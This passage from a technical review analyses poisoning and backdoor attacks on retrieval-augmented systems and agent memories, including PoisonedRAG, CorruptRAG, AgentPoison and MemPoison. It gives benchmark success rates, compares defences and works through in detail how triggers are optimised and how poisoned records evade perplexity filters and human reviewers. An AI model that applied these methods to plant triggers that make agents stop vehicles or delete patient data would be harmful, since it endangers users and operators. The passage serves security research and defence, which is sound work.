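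This agrees with what Ben-Tov and Sharif found about the dot product. These two attacks are much less dangerous to a system that ranks by cosine than their original papers suggest.

Success rates for attacks that aim at a refusal need a further check, because a model may also say that it doesn't know when the search finds nothing useful. With the ANCE embedder, BadRAG and Phantom were each counted as succeeding on 35% of the NQ queries, even though the system retrieved none of their passages. The trigger word itself probably disturbed the search. Adding a trigger often led to a refusal even without an attack, and the benchmark excluded such queries, but apparently only for its default embedder.

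### Stores that hold images

A multimodal system stores images together with text, and a user can ask about a photograph. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents two attacks on such systems. The targeted attack plants false material for a particular question and reached an ASR of up to 56%, even with restricted access to the system. The same poisoned material worked with four different retrievers without being optimised again. The untargeted attack reduced the system's accuracy to 0% across all queries with a single poisoned item. Unlike the passages of Zhong and colleagues, this item ruins the answers as well as the retrieval, but the attacker can't choose what the wrong answers will be.

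Other targeted attacks on image stores have done better than 56%. The 2025 benchmark tested 50 target questions on a store of about 480,000 image-text pairs. The attacker took the image from the user's question and attached a description that supported a false answer. The image serves the same purpose as the copied question in PoisonedRAG, and the description replaces the false passage. This attack succeeded in 68% to 96% of tests, depending on the model. However, it assumes that the attacker has the same image the user will submit, which is plausible for a famous picture but not for a photo someone has just taken.

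### More correct texts in the store

The benchmark tests many of these attacks under the same conditions, but it is not an independent check on CorruptRAG because Baolei Zhang is the lead author of both papers. By default, Contriever retrieves the top five texts by cosine similarity (k = 5), and GPT-4o-mini answers the question. Another model call checks whether the answer matches the attacker's. Some attacks had perfect precision and recall in this set-up, which is possible only with five poisoned texts per question, so the benchmark does not test whether CorruptRAG needs just one, as its paper claims.

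PoisonedRAG's black-box version reached an ASR of 62% on NQ, compared with 97% in the original paper, although the system retrieved its texts just as reliably. Much of the gap depends on which model writes the false passages. The ASR rose to 84% when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o-mini as the writer. GPT-4o-mini often failed to produce a passage that passed PoisonedRAG's own check, even after the maximum number of attempts. Comparisons between papers are therefore rough. Zhang and colleagues got 69% with a single PoisonedRAG text and the same answering model, which is higher than the benchmark result with five texts.

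The benchmark then added correct texts to the store for each target question, either 5 or 30 of them. These are the success rates on NQ:

| Attack | Original store | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| A command to give the false answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% |
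| AgentPoison, adapted to cause refusals | 99% | 5% | 3% |

Most attacks failed because correct texts pushed the poisoned ones out of the top five. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG held up best, still succeeding on 44% of the MS-MARCO questions with 30 correct texts added. (The paper's introduction credits the template version with this, but its results show it was the rewritten one.) Its texts were again more persuasive to the model. With 5 correct texts added, 40% of the texts retrieved for NQ questions were CorruptRAG's, compared with 48% for PoisonedRAG, yet CorruptRAG succeeded more than four times as often.

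The benchmark's researchers conclude that a store with plenty of relevant material offers some protection. Their test probably overstates this protection, because they put the target question at the front of every correct text, which gave those texts the same retrieval advantage as the poisoned ones. A real operator doesn't know which questions an attacker will choose, and ordinary documents don't begin with the user's question.

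### Conversations, adaptive retrieval and agents

The benchmark tested six more elaborate retrieval designs on NQ with the original store. PoisonedRAG succeeded in 48% to 70% of tests on five of them, including systems that search repeatedly or draft several candidate answers. The sixth, FLARE, first drafts an answer from the model's own knowledge and searches only if the model assigns the draft a low probability. It cut PoisonedRAG's ASR to 11% and the rewritten CorruptRAG's to 12%.

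FLARE protects against poisoning, but its accuracy was only 64% to 68% under all seven attacks that aimed at a false answer, while the basic system had answered 82% of the same questions correctly before any attack. FLARE's accuracy hardly changed from one attack to the next, which suggests that it mostly answered without looking anything up. One of the main reasons to have a store is to answer questions the model can't answer alone, and FLARE would be little help with those if it rarely used the store.

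Multi-turn dialogue also made the attacks less reliable. The researchers turned each target question into the last turn of a five-turn dialogue, with pronouns in place of names. The system then rewrote that turn as a full question before searching, and the rewritten question matched the poisoned texts less closely. PoisonedRAG's share of the retrieved texts fell from 96% to 65%, and its ASR fell from 62% to 44%.

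The agent test ran a ReAct agent with a memory of 10,000 entries on seven language models. The document attacks were easy to adapt because the attacker could use the target question as the part of the entry that the agent searches and put the poisoned text in the other part. The rewritten CorruptRAG succeeded in 51% to 94% of tests, and PoisonedRAG in 25% to 67%. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes. AgentPoison's success rate ranged from 4% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% on GPT-4o. Its goal here was to make the agent reply that it didn't know, so these figures don't measure how often it can cause a harmful action.

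### Seven defences against thirteen attacks

The benchmark also ran every attack against seven defences. The table shows the ASR on NQ for three of the attacks.

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, rewritten | AgentPoison, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the query before the search | 62% | 83% | 48% |
| InstructRAG | Asks the model to explain how the texts support its answer | 57% | 62% | 4% |
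| RobustRAG | Answers from each text separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 26% | 49% |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the texts with what the model already knows | 58% | 69% | 8% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes texts that a language model finds surprising | 60% | 89% | 100% |
| Norm filter | Removes texts with unusually long vectors | 61% | 89% | 100% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters the retrieved texts, removes suspicious ones, then draws on the model's knowledge | 5% | 4% | 2% |

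InstructRAG and AstuteRAG worked well against attacks that cause refusals. A model that can fall back on its own knowledge can still answer when a text merely tells it not to, but a plausible false claim is harder to dismiss. The norm filter failed completely, but this is little evidence of how useful it would be in systems that rank by dot product. The test used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so an attacker had nothing to gain from poisoned texts with long vectors.

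TrustRAG looks clearly best on ASR, but it can reduce accuracy. Its first stage often removed all the retrieved texts, even when all of them were clean, and discarding the evidence produces a low ASR against almost any attack. On HotpotQA with 5 correct texts added, the undefended system answered 64% of questions correctly under PoisonedRAG's black-box attack, while the system with TrustRAG answered 57%. In the same test, Phantom had no effect on the undefended system, which scored 100%, but accuracy with TrustRAG was again 57%.

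### Retriever type, chunk size and k

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, measured how a system's settings affect whether it retrieves a poisoned text. They kept the attack the same and ran 432 configurations on 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, then used a regression to estimate the effect of each setting. Compared with BM25 keyword search, an embedder lowered the chance of retrieving a poisoned text by 4 percentage points, and a retriever that follows links between related documents lowered it by 17. The poisoned texts repeated the question's key terms, which probably made keyword search more likely to retrieve them.

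Before indexing documents, a system cuts them into chunks. Pereira and colleagues tried chunk sizes of 512 and 768 tokens, and the difference was not among the five strongest influences on retrieval. A poisoned paragraph probably fits into one chunk at either size, so the result may not hold for much smaller chunks. Adding a second, clean copy of the store mattered more, since it lowered the poisoned text's rank by an average of 1.7 places. Also poisoning the second copy cancelled almost all of that effect.

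Raising k from 2 to 5 raised the chance of retrieving a poisoned text by 9 points, whereas Zou and colleagues found that a large k weakens PoisonedRAG. A larger k can have either result because it gives a low-ranking poisoned text a better chance of reaching the prompt, but also brings in more clean texts to compete with the poisoned texts that would have been retrieved anyway. Which effect is larger depends on the attack and on the store. Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when they raised k from 5 to 30. In the benchmark, a larger k made both versions of CorruptRAG more successful on NQ with 5 correct texts added, but did not help the other attacks.

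The small advantage of embedders over keyword search did not appear in the other study. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured retrieval on two small scientific collections, with k = 10 and five poisoned texts that each contained the full query. On a collection about nutrition and health, BM25 retrieved at least one poisoned text for 88% of queries, and a small modern embedder did so for 99%. On the other, a collection of scientific claims, both figures were 100%.

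Sung and colleagues also tested how much of the query an attacker needs to know. They ran 162 long queries from the claims collection through a hybrid of BM25 and an older vector method. Poisoned texts containing two randomly chosen words from the query, about a fifth of its meaningful words, reached the top ten in 40% of cases. With four words, they did so in 90%. The collection has only 5,183 documents, and a larger one would provide more competition for the top ten. Even so, an attacker who can guess a few words of a question may be able to get a poisoned text retrieved without GASLITE's optimisation or access to the embedder.

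## Uniqueness and compactness: moving triggered queries to a region of their own

Most attacks on document stores rely on some knowledge of the target queries, even if only the topic or a word that users are likely to type. AgentPoison's attacker knows only that a query will contain the trigger, so they cannot use PoisonedRAG's method of writing an entry close to the query. AgentPoison instead searches for a short trigger that moves almost any query containing it to the region of the embedding space where the poisoned entries lie.

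### The attacker's two aims

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues aim to make the agent take an action the attacker has chosen when a query contains the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this kind of attack a backdoor.

Let x be the trigger, and let q ⊕ x be the query q with the trigger inserted, at the end or anywhere else. As before, E(q; D ∪ Γ) stands for the k entries retrieved for q from the store D and the poisoned entries Γ. The attacker wants both of these probabilities to be as high as possible:

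P[ LLM(q ⊕ x, E(q ⊕ x; D ∪ Γ)) = a* ]

P[ LLM(q, E(q; D ∪ Γ)) = a_q ]

Here q is a random query of the kind the agent normally receives, a* is the attacker's action, and a_q is the normal action for q. The attacker's action is stopping suddenly for the driving agent and deleting a patient's data for EHRAgent.

PoisonedRAG's objective has no counterpart to the second probability and hardly needs one, because few other questions retrieve a text written for one question. AgentPoison's entries have to work for all sorts of queries, so ordinary queries are more likely to retrieve them too. Each accidental sudden stop could lead an operator to inspect the memory.

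The attacker can't easily improve a trigger by measuring these probabilities. An entry is either in the top k or outside it, so many small changes to the trigger leave the retrieved entries unchanged, and the attacker can't tell which change to try next. Chen and colleagues therefore optimise a substitute based on distances, which shift a little with almost every change. The substitute covers only retrieval, and two further conditions, on the agent's action and on how naturally the trigger reads, restrict the search.

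The method works because these agents search only the stored queries, called keys, and not the solutions paired with them, called values. A poisoned key is an ordinary query with the trigger inserted, and its value contains the attacker's example. Poisoned keys and future queries with the trigger are therefore the same kind of text, so a trigger that brings the embeddings of all such texts close together also brings a future query close to the poisoned keys. This would follow less directly in a document store that uses one embedder for questions and another for passages.

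### The two losses

A loss is a number that an optimisation tries to make as small as possible. The attacker takes a sample Q of ordinary queries, inserts the same candidate trigger x into each, and computes two losses from the resulting vectors. The first is the uniqueness loss:

L_uni(x) = −(1/(N · |Q|)) · Σₙ Σ_q ‖f(q ⊕ x) − cₙ‖

The symbols have these meanings:

- |Q| is the number of queries in the sample, and the inner sum runs over all of them.
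- f(q ⊕ x) is the vector that the embedder gives to the query with the trigger.
- c₁, …, c_N are the centres of N clusters of ordinary keys, and the outer sum runs over them.
- ‖a − b‖ is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the points a and b.

An algorithm such as k-means finds the centres by sorting the keys into N groups of neighbours and averaging each group. This saves measuring the distance to every key in a memory like the driving agent's, which held about 23,000 experiences. The formula averages the distances from all the triggered queries to all the centres, and the minus sign makes a large average distance count as a small loss. (The paper's prose leaves out the minus sign. Without it, the optimisation would pull triggered queries towards the ordinary keys.)

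The compactness loss is the average distance from the triggered queries to their own mean, m(x):

L_cpt(x) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_q ‖f(q ⊕ x) − m(x)‖, where m(x) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_q f(q ⊕ x)

It would be 0 if the trigger sent every query to exactly the same point. The search looks for the trigger that minimises the two together:

L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x)

The positive weight λ sets how much compactness counts relative to uniqueness. If λ is close to 0, the search accepts a trigger that scatters queries as long as they land far from the ordinary keys. If λ is very large, the search favours a trigger that groups queries tightly, wherever the group lies. Chen and colleagues list their other main settings but give no value for λ or N, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose both.

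### An example on a circle

Suppose an embedder maps every text to a unit vector in a plane, so an angle is enough to describe each vector. The smaller the angle between two vectors, the higher their cosine similarity. Suppose also that three ordinary keys lie at 0°, 30° and 60°, a poisoned key lies at 200°, and the agent retrieves only the closest entry (k = 1).

| Query | Angle to nearest ordinary key | Angle to poisoned key | Retrieved entry |
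|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger, at 195° | 135° | 5° | Poisoned |
| With trigger, at 200° | 140° | 0° | Poisoned |
| With trigger, at 205° | 145° | 5° | Poisoned |
| Without trigger, at 40° | 10° | 160° | Ordinary |

The trigger works every time. The clean query at 40° does not retrieve the poisoned key, and would not with k = 2 or k = 3 either, because all three ordinary keys are closer.

A trigger that is compact but not unique might put the triggered queries at 40°, 45° and 50°, with the poisoned key at 45°. The triggered queries still retrieve the poisoned key, but so does the clean query at 40°, because it is 5° from the poisoned key and 10° from the nearest ordinary one. The attacker's second aim therefore fails. In a real memory, the first aim would probably be harder to achieve too, since some of the thousands of ordinary keys would lie between the triggered queries and the poisoned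 key.

Now suppose the poisoned key is back at 200° but the trigger is not compact, and one of the three triggered queries lands at 300° instead of 205°. That query is 60° from the ordinary key at 0° and 100° from the poisoned key, so the agent retrieves the ordinary key and the attack fails.

The losses rank these triggers as the attacker would. The calculation below treats each ordinary key as its own cluster centre.

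| Triggered queries | L_uni | L_cpt | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195°, 200°, 205° | −1.95 | 0.06 | −1.89 |
| 40°, 45°, 50° (not unique) | −0.43 | 0.06 | −0.37 |
| 195°, 200°, 300° (not compact) | −1.76 | 0.69 | −1.06 |

The first trigger has the lowest total for any positive λ. The scattered trigger does better than the crowded one at λ = 1, but worse when λ is above about 2.1.

### Whether a short string can move a whole query

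In the circle example, the triggered queries can be placed anywhere. With a real embedder, the trigger's few tokens have to affect the embedding more than the rest of the query does. Chen and colleagues plotted query embeddings over the course of the search for five embedders, and the queries with the trigger gradually formed a group apart from the ordinary ones. The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, though, which can distort distances.

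Better evidence comes from a later attack with similar goals. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 ordinary records of conversations with an assistant, made a triggered version of each, and measured cosine similarities in the embedder's full space. Triggered texts were much more similar to one another than to ordinary records. Ordinary records were also more similar to one another than to triggered texts, which is why clean queries tend to fetch clean entries.

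Wang and colleagues also examined the embedder's attention weights, which control how much each token influences the others. In an example about traffic lights, adding the trigger shifted attention away from words such as "red" and "light" and towards the trigger itself. That would explain how a few tokens can dominate the vector, but the evidence is a single example from the embedder's last layer.

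### Why a few entries are enough

Without a compact trigger, the attacker would have to spread poisoned entries over the whole space. If the triggered queries in the example landed at 100°, 200° and 300°, the poisoned key at 200° would catch only one of them, and the attacker would need three keys. Ben-Tov and Sharif faced the same problem when they targeted widely spread questions in document stores. Uniqueness also reduces the number of poisoned entries needed. If ordinary keys shared the region, they would take places in the top k, and the attacker would have to add more entries to win those places back.

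How compact the group has to be depends on how isolated it is. Suppose that all the triggered queries and poisoned keys lie within a distance r of a point m, and that every ordinary key is more than 3r from m. Then:

1. A triggered query and a poisoned key are at most r + r = 2r apart.
2. A triggered query and an ordinary key are more than 3r − r = 2r apart.
3. Every triggered query is therefore closer to every poisoned key than to any ordinary key.

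In the first version of the circle example, r is about 0.09 and the nearest ordinary key is about 1.9 from m, so the condition holds easily. When it holds, k poisoned entries fill the top k, and a single one always ranks first. Adding ordinary entries does not change this unless they fall inside the isolated region, so the number of poisoned entries does not have to grow with the store.

The experiments fit this reasoning. When Wang and colleagues increased a memory from 1,000 to 7,000 ordinary records, their single poisoned record still ranked first for more than 95% of queries with the trigger. Chen and colleagues report an average ASR-r of 62% with one poisoned entry. But ASR-r requires every retrieved entry to be poisoned, so a single entry can succeed only when k = 1. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that retrieve several examples, because the poisoned example would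 compete with good ones.

### Where low losses do not guarantee retrieval

The losses measure Euclidean distance, while the agent ranks entries by cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1 this makes no difference, because

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 · cos(a, b)

and the closest entry is also the most similar one. If the vectors differ in length, the two measures can disagree. A triggered query at (10, 0) is 9 units from a cluster centre at (1, 0), which improves the uniqueness loss, yet the two vectors point the same way and have a cosine of 1. Compactness can mislead too. The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart, but their vectors are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Under cosine similarity only direction counts, as Ben-Tov and Sharif point out, so a search that lengthens or shortens vectors can lower the losses without making retrieval any more likely.

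This problem may have affected AgentPoison in practice. The published graph of the combined loss for its question-answering agent has a scale from 3 to 7. With vectors of length 1, L_uni lies between −2 and 0, and L_cpt lies between 0 and 1. Values that high would require either a λ above 3 or longer vectors, and the paper does not specify which applies.

Cluster centres also represent the keys imperfectly, because they can fail to reflect an isolated key in a sparse region. Suppose the ordinary keys in the circle example form three large clusters around 0°, 30° and 60°, plus one unusual key at 198°. K-means may assign that key to the cluster at 60°, whose centre hardly moves, so the losses stay almost the same. But the triggered query at 195° is now 3° from the unusual key and 5° from the poisoned one, so the agent retrieves the unusual key.

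Averaging over the centres also lets a trigger score well by landing on one cluster, if that cluster is far from all the others. With centres at 350°, 0°, 10° and 180°, a triggered query at 180° has an average distance of 1.50 from them, and one at 90° has an average of 1.41. The uniqueness loss is therefore lower at 180°, where a cluster of ordinary keys lies, than at 90°, where there is none.

MemPoison's version of the uniqueness loss avoids this. The penalty for each centre is max(0, δ − distance), where δ is a safety margin. A centre beyond δ adds nothing, so extra distance from one cluster cannot make up for being too close to another. With δ = 1, the query at 180° has an average penalty of 0.25 and the query at 90° has none. Wang and colleagues also square the distances in the compactness loss, which penalises stray queries like the one at 300° more heavily, since a triggered query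 twice as far from the mean counts four times as much.

MemPoison's ablation, which removed one part of the attack at a time, shows that both goals mattered. With both losses, the poisoned record ranked first for 94–98% of triggered queries, depending on the agent. The range fell to 24–56% without the compactness loss and to 33–78% without the uniqueness loss. (In AgentPoison's ablation, removing uniqueness hurt retrieval more than removing compactness.) Removing the uniqueness loss also lowered MemPoison's accuracy on clean queries by 4 to 6 points. That is weak evidence for the second aim, because each agent had only 100 test queries, and one agent scored 3 points higher under the full attack than with no attack.

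It is less clear that the revised losses are better than AgentPoison's. Wang and colleagues also compared the attacks on a store that keeps text exactly as written and held one poisoned entry and 2,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the share of triggered queries for which the poisoned entry ranked first.

| Attack | Personal assistant | Medical agent | Financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 83% | 59% | 43% |
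| MemPoison's trigger, simply attached to the harmful content | 97% | 50% | 67% |
| Full MemPoison | 100% | 94% | 92% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison of the triggers, because AgentPoison's trigger was also simply attached to the content. MemPoison's trigger did better on two agents and worse on the third. Most of the full attack's advantage on the medical and financial agents came from a sentence linking the trigger to the harmful content, so it does not show that a margin works better than an average. AgentPoison was also at a disadvantage because its original design keeps the harmful content in the value, where it cannot affect the key's vector.

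AgentPoison's search takes the cluster centres of the target's store as an input, which seems to require some access to the store's contents. But Wang and colleagues optimised their trigger only on data for the personal assistant, and the full attack still worked on the medical and financial agents. An attacker may therefore be able to use a public set of queries in place of the target's own keys.

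## Coherence and the target action: limits on the choice of trigger

A trigger can move queries to a region of their own and still be useless to the attacker. It might be such obvious gibberish that a filter rejects the query, or it might retrieve the poisoned examples without leading the agent to copy them. AgentPoison therefore minimises the combined uniqueness and compactness loss subject to two constraints:

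L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh

The target loss, L_tar, depends on how likely the agent is to choose the attacker's action. The coherence loss, L_coh, measures how unnatural a query reads once it contains the trigger. Each η is a limit that the attacker sets.

### The coherence loss and perplexity

Let t₁, …, t_T be the tokens of a query with the trigger in it. The coherence loss is the average negative log-probability of those tokens:

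L_coh = −(1/T) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Chen and colleagues take the probabilities from GPT-2 rather than the agent's own model, so the attacker can compute this loss on an ordinary computer. Perplexity = exp(L_coh), so adding 0.69 to the loss doubles the perplexity. A loss of 2.7 gives a perplexity of about 15, roughly what the paper reports for the driving agent, and a loss of 6.2 gives about 490, roughly what it reports for EHRAgent.

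The loss is an average over the whole query, so a long query can hide a strange trigger. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a loss of 2.5 each and that a trigger of six tokens has a loss of 8 per token:

| Text scored | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Any query without the trigger | 2.50 | 12 |
| Query of 100 tokens plus the trigger | 2.81 | 17 |
| Query of 14 tokens plus the trigger | 4.15 | 63 |
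| Ten tokens that include the whole trigger | 5.80 | 330 |

The trigger is equally odd in the last three rows. The driving agent's queries are long because they describe the car's speed and the objects around it, so a low perplexity is weak evidence that the trigger itself is natural. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which deals with manipulated product descriptions, avoids the problem by scoring text in windows of ten tokens and using the worst window's score.

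Coherence and uniqueness conflict to some extent, because uniqueness favours triggers that make a query unlike ordinary queries, while coherence favours words that are probable under a language model. A trigger can satisfy both, since a sentence on an unrelated subject can still be fluent, but requiring coherence leaves fewer triggers to choose from. This restriction seems to have little effect on ASR-r, which rose by 2 to 4 points on two of the three agents when the coherence loss was removed and fell by a similar amount on the third.

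### The target loss and a limit that excludes nothing

The target loss is the average probability, with a minus sign, that the language model chooses the attacker's action a* for a query with the trigger:

L_tar(x) = −(1/|Q|) · Σ_q P[ LLM(q ⊕ x, E(q ⊕ x; D ∪ Γ)) = a* ]

The target-action condition is AgentPoison's counterpart to PoisonedRAG's generation condition. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker meets that condition by rewriting the poisoned passage. In AgentPoison, the attacker changes only the trigger, which appears both in the query and in the keys of the poisoned entries. Each new candidate trigger therefore changes the entries in Γ, so the attacker has to repeat the retrieval and run the language model on every query in the sample to compute its target loss exactly.

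The printed constraint contains a mistake. Chen and colleagues set η_tar to 0.8, so the constraint is L_tar(x) ≤ 0.8. But the loss is the negative of a probability and always lies between −1 and 0, so every possible trigger satisfies the constraint, including one that never produces the attacker's action. The NeurIPS version has the same formula and threshold.

The constraint presumably means that the average probability must be at least 0.8, or L_tar(x) ≤ −0.8. Chen and colleagues remark that most candidates fail the constraint early in the search, which would be impossible if the limit were +0.8. They also call the setting an "ASR threshold" in their code's documentation, which suggests a minimum success rate, although the example value there is 0.5. Even on this reading, 0.8 is a goal for the search rather than a guaranteed result, and the average ASR-a in the experiments was about 59%.

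### Why text is hard to optimise

Gradient methods normally improve a number through repeated small changes, but an attacker cannot change a word slightly, only replace it with another. Trying every combination is also impractical. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ passages of 30 tokens. AgentPoison's triggers had only two to six tokens, but the same vocabulary would still allow about a billion triggers of two tokens and 10²⁷ of six.

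One might instead optimise the vectors that represent the tokens, since these can change gradually, but Su and colleagues point out that the best vectors may not correspond to any actual text. Like PoisonedRAG's white-box attack, AgentPoison compromises by keeping to real tokens and using gradients to find candidate replacements. This method comes from *HotFlip* (2017), an attack that changed single characters to fool a text classifier.

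Inside an embedder, each token starts out as a vector of its own. Let e_old be the vector of the current token, e_new the vector of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the current token's vector. The estimated change in the loss is

(e_new − e_old) · g

If e_old = (1, 1) and g = (2, −1), a replacement at (0, 1) has an estimated change of −2 and one at (2, 2) has an estimated change of +1, so the first looks promising. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that an exact comparison would need a separate run of the model for every possible swap. Estimating the change for every word in the vocabulary needs only one backward pass, the computation that produces the gradient.

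The estimate is crude because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. When Su and colleagues compared the estimated ranking with the true one, the top-ranked replacement was the best one 9% of the time, and the best one was in the top ten 58% of the time. An attacker therefore has to shortlist many replacements and compute their actual losses.

### The search in outline

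AgentPoison's search repeats a short cycle:

1. A language model suggests a phrase related to the agent's task, which becomes the first trigger.
2. The search picks a position in the trigger at random and uses the gradient of L_uni + λ · L_cpt to shortlist replacement tokens.
3. It draws a smaller set from the shortlist, with a preference for tokens that keep the coherence loss low.
4. It discards candidates that weaken the target action.
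5. It keeps a remaining candidate that improves the combined loss, and returns to step 2 until the trigger stops improving.

Checking coherence first saves computation, because a small model can do it with little compute and the more demanding check on the agent's action runs only after most candidates have been eliminated.

Neither constraint is as strict in the search as it is in the formula. The paper sets no fixed value for η_coh, because a suitable limit depends on the data. Step 3 makes fluent tokens more likely without ruling out awkward ones. As printed, the rule favours tokens with higher coherence loss, which would produce gibberish, so a minus sign appears to be missing. Step 4 accepts a candidate that misses the target threshold if its target loss is no higher than in the previous round. Without this exception, the search would have few candidates early on.

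The search doesn't necessarily find the best trigger. Chen and colleagues describe it as a beam search, which develops several candidates side by side, but the conference version gives a beam size of 1. The search therefore improves a single trigger step by step and can get stuck where no single replacement helps, even if changing two tokens together would. It also chooses positions at random, which adds to the problem. Su and colleagues criticise HotFlip for the same feature, because it can return to a position where it has just failed. Their method compares replacements at all positions, and with one poisoned passage and the ANCE embedder, its success rates were 15 and 17 points higher than HotFlip's on two datasets. A more thorough search might also improve AgentPoison's triggers, so AgentPoison's results are not an upper limit on this kind of attack.

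The coherence preference matters because a search that only rewards retrieval usually produces bad prose. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that HotFlip's passages were very similar to their targets in the embedding space but "extremely disorganized" as text, and a perplexity filter easily identified them. Word-level versions of HotFlip use a different restriction, intended to preserve meaning, which requires the new word's vector to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the old one's. AgentPoison neither has nor needs this rule, because its trigger doesn't have to mean the same thing as the phrase it started from.

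### Estimating the target loss without access to the model

For a black-box model, Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of a* by running the model N times and counting how often it chooses a*. They support this with a theorem on how many samples are enough:

N ≥ (64/ε²) · (2d · ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ))

Here ε is the error the attacker tolerates, γ is the probability that the estimate misses by more than ε, and d is the dimension, which measures the complexity of the functions involved. The paper calls the requirement polynomial because N grows roughly with 1/ε², which is much slower than exponential growth.

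In practice the numbers are large. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and the smallest possible dimension, d = 1:

N ≥ 6,400 · (2 · 4.79 + 4.38) ≈ 89,000

Even with that sample size, the estimate may be wrong by 10 percentage points. With d = 100, the bound is about 6.2 million. The paper gives no value of d for any language model, so an attacker cannot use the theorem to choose N.

The proof also has gaps. It first replaces the count with a test of whether a* is more probable than the runner-up, the most probable other action. Suppose a* has a probability of 0.51 for every query and one other action has the remaining 0.49. The true target loss is −0.51, but a* passes the test every time, so the estimate is −1 however many samples are used. The count would be a fair estimate if the model sampled actions according to their probabilities, but the proof uses the test instead of that count.

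The next step assumes that the functions giving these probabilities form a vector space. The paper doesn't show this, and sums of probabilities can exceed 1, so they are not always probabilities. The proof shows that the dimension in the sampling formula can be one higher than the dimension of that space, but the final bound uses the lower number. Using the higher number raises the sample count in the first example from 89,000 to about 151,000.

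The theorem is a poor guide to how many tests an attacker needs, because it relies on a general result about learning, and measuring one trigger's success rate is a simpler problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 185 independent tests are enough for the same ε and γ. To compare 100 triggers with a 95% chance that every estimate is within ε, the attacker needs at most 415 tests per trigger, or 41,500 in total. Sampling is therefore feasible for checking a few finished triggers, but it requires many tests inside a search. An error of 0.1 may also be too large for step 4, where the difference from the previous round can be much smaller.

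### Altered actions and genuine examples

The trigger determines which entries the agent retrieves, but the action comes from the examples in those entries. Chen and colleagues use two kinds of poisoned example.

The attacker makes an altered example, which the paper calls an adversarial backdoor, by taking an ordinary record, adding the trigger to the query and replacing the action with a*. For a "spurious correlation" example, the attacker finds a genuine record in which the action was already a* and only adds the trigger to the query. In the driving agent's memory, these are records of cars that were right to stop. The agent then retrieves several examples that all contain the trigger and end in a stop, and may treat the trigger as a reason to stop.

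An invented pair of records shows the difference:

| | Situation | Recorded action | Attacker's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered example | Clear road | Stop | Adds the trigger and changes the action |
| Genuine example with trigger | Pedestrian crossing | Stop | Adds the trigger |

A reviewer who compares the first record's action with its situation will notice the error. The second record passes that check because stopping was correct. An operator could replay every record like it in a simulator and find nothing wrong. The evidence is the added phrase and its repeated appearance with the same action across records.

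A diagram in the paper shows how a correct action can become dangerous when the agent copies it into a new situation. (The captions of the two diagrams of poisoned examples seem to be swapped.) In the retrieved record, the car is stationary with a bicycle nearby, and the plan is to stop. In the new situation, the car is moving at nearly 6 metres per second with a motorcycle in front of it. The agent copies the plan, producing a path that moves the car only about one metre in the next three seconds. The prompt also contains the agent's standard examples, which have no trigger and include a car that keeps moving. This contrast may strengthen the false association between the trigger and stopping.

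Research on training-data poisoning makes a similar distinction. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to training examples and gives them the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class (*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, 2023). Dirty-label examples are easier to notice. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech". Anyone who reads the tweet will suspect the label, but a clean-label example doesn't raise this suspicion because its label is correct.

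Clean-label attacks are generally harder to make work, because the model can predict the label from the example's content and so learns to rely less on the trigger. *HalluProbe* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that process images and text, also describes them as less effective but stealthier. The same should apply to an agent's memory, where a pedestrian explains a decision to stop better than a stray phrase does. Chen and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this, because they used genuine examples only for the driving agent and altered ones for the other two.

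The attacker can use genuine examples only if the memory, or a similar public dataset, contains records of the target action. Stops are common in driving, but records of a health agent deleting a patient's data are probably rare. For the question-answering agent, the target action is a reasoning step that mentions the trigger, and no genuine record would contain such a step.

### What "coherence" leaves out

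Chen and colleagues write that the coherence loss makes the trigger fit the meaning of the whole query, because the attacker can insert it anywhere, even between two sentences. The loss partly accounts for context, since GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it. But it measures how predictable the words are, not whether a person would say them to this agent or whether the poisoned record agrees with the others in memory.

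Predictability is not even a reliable sign of meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexities of three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

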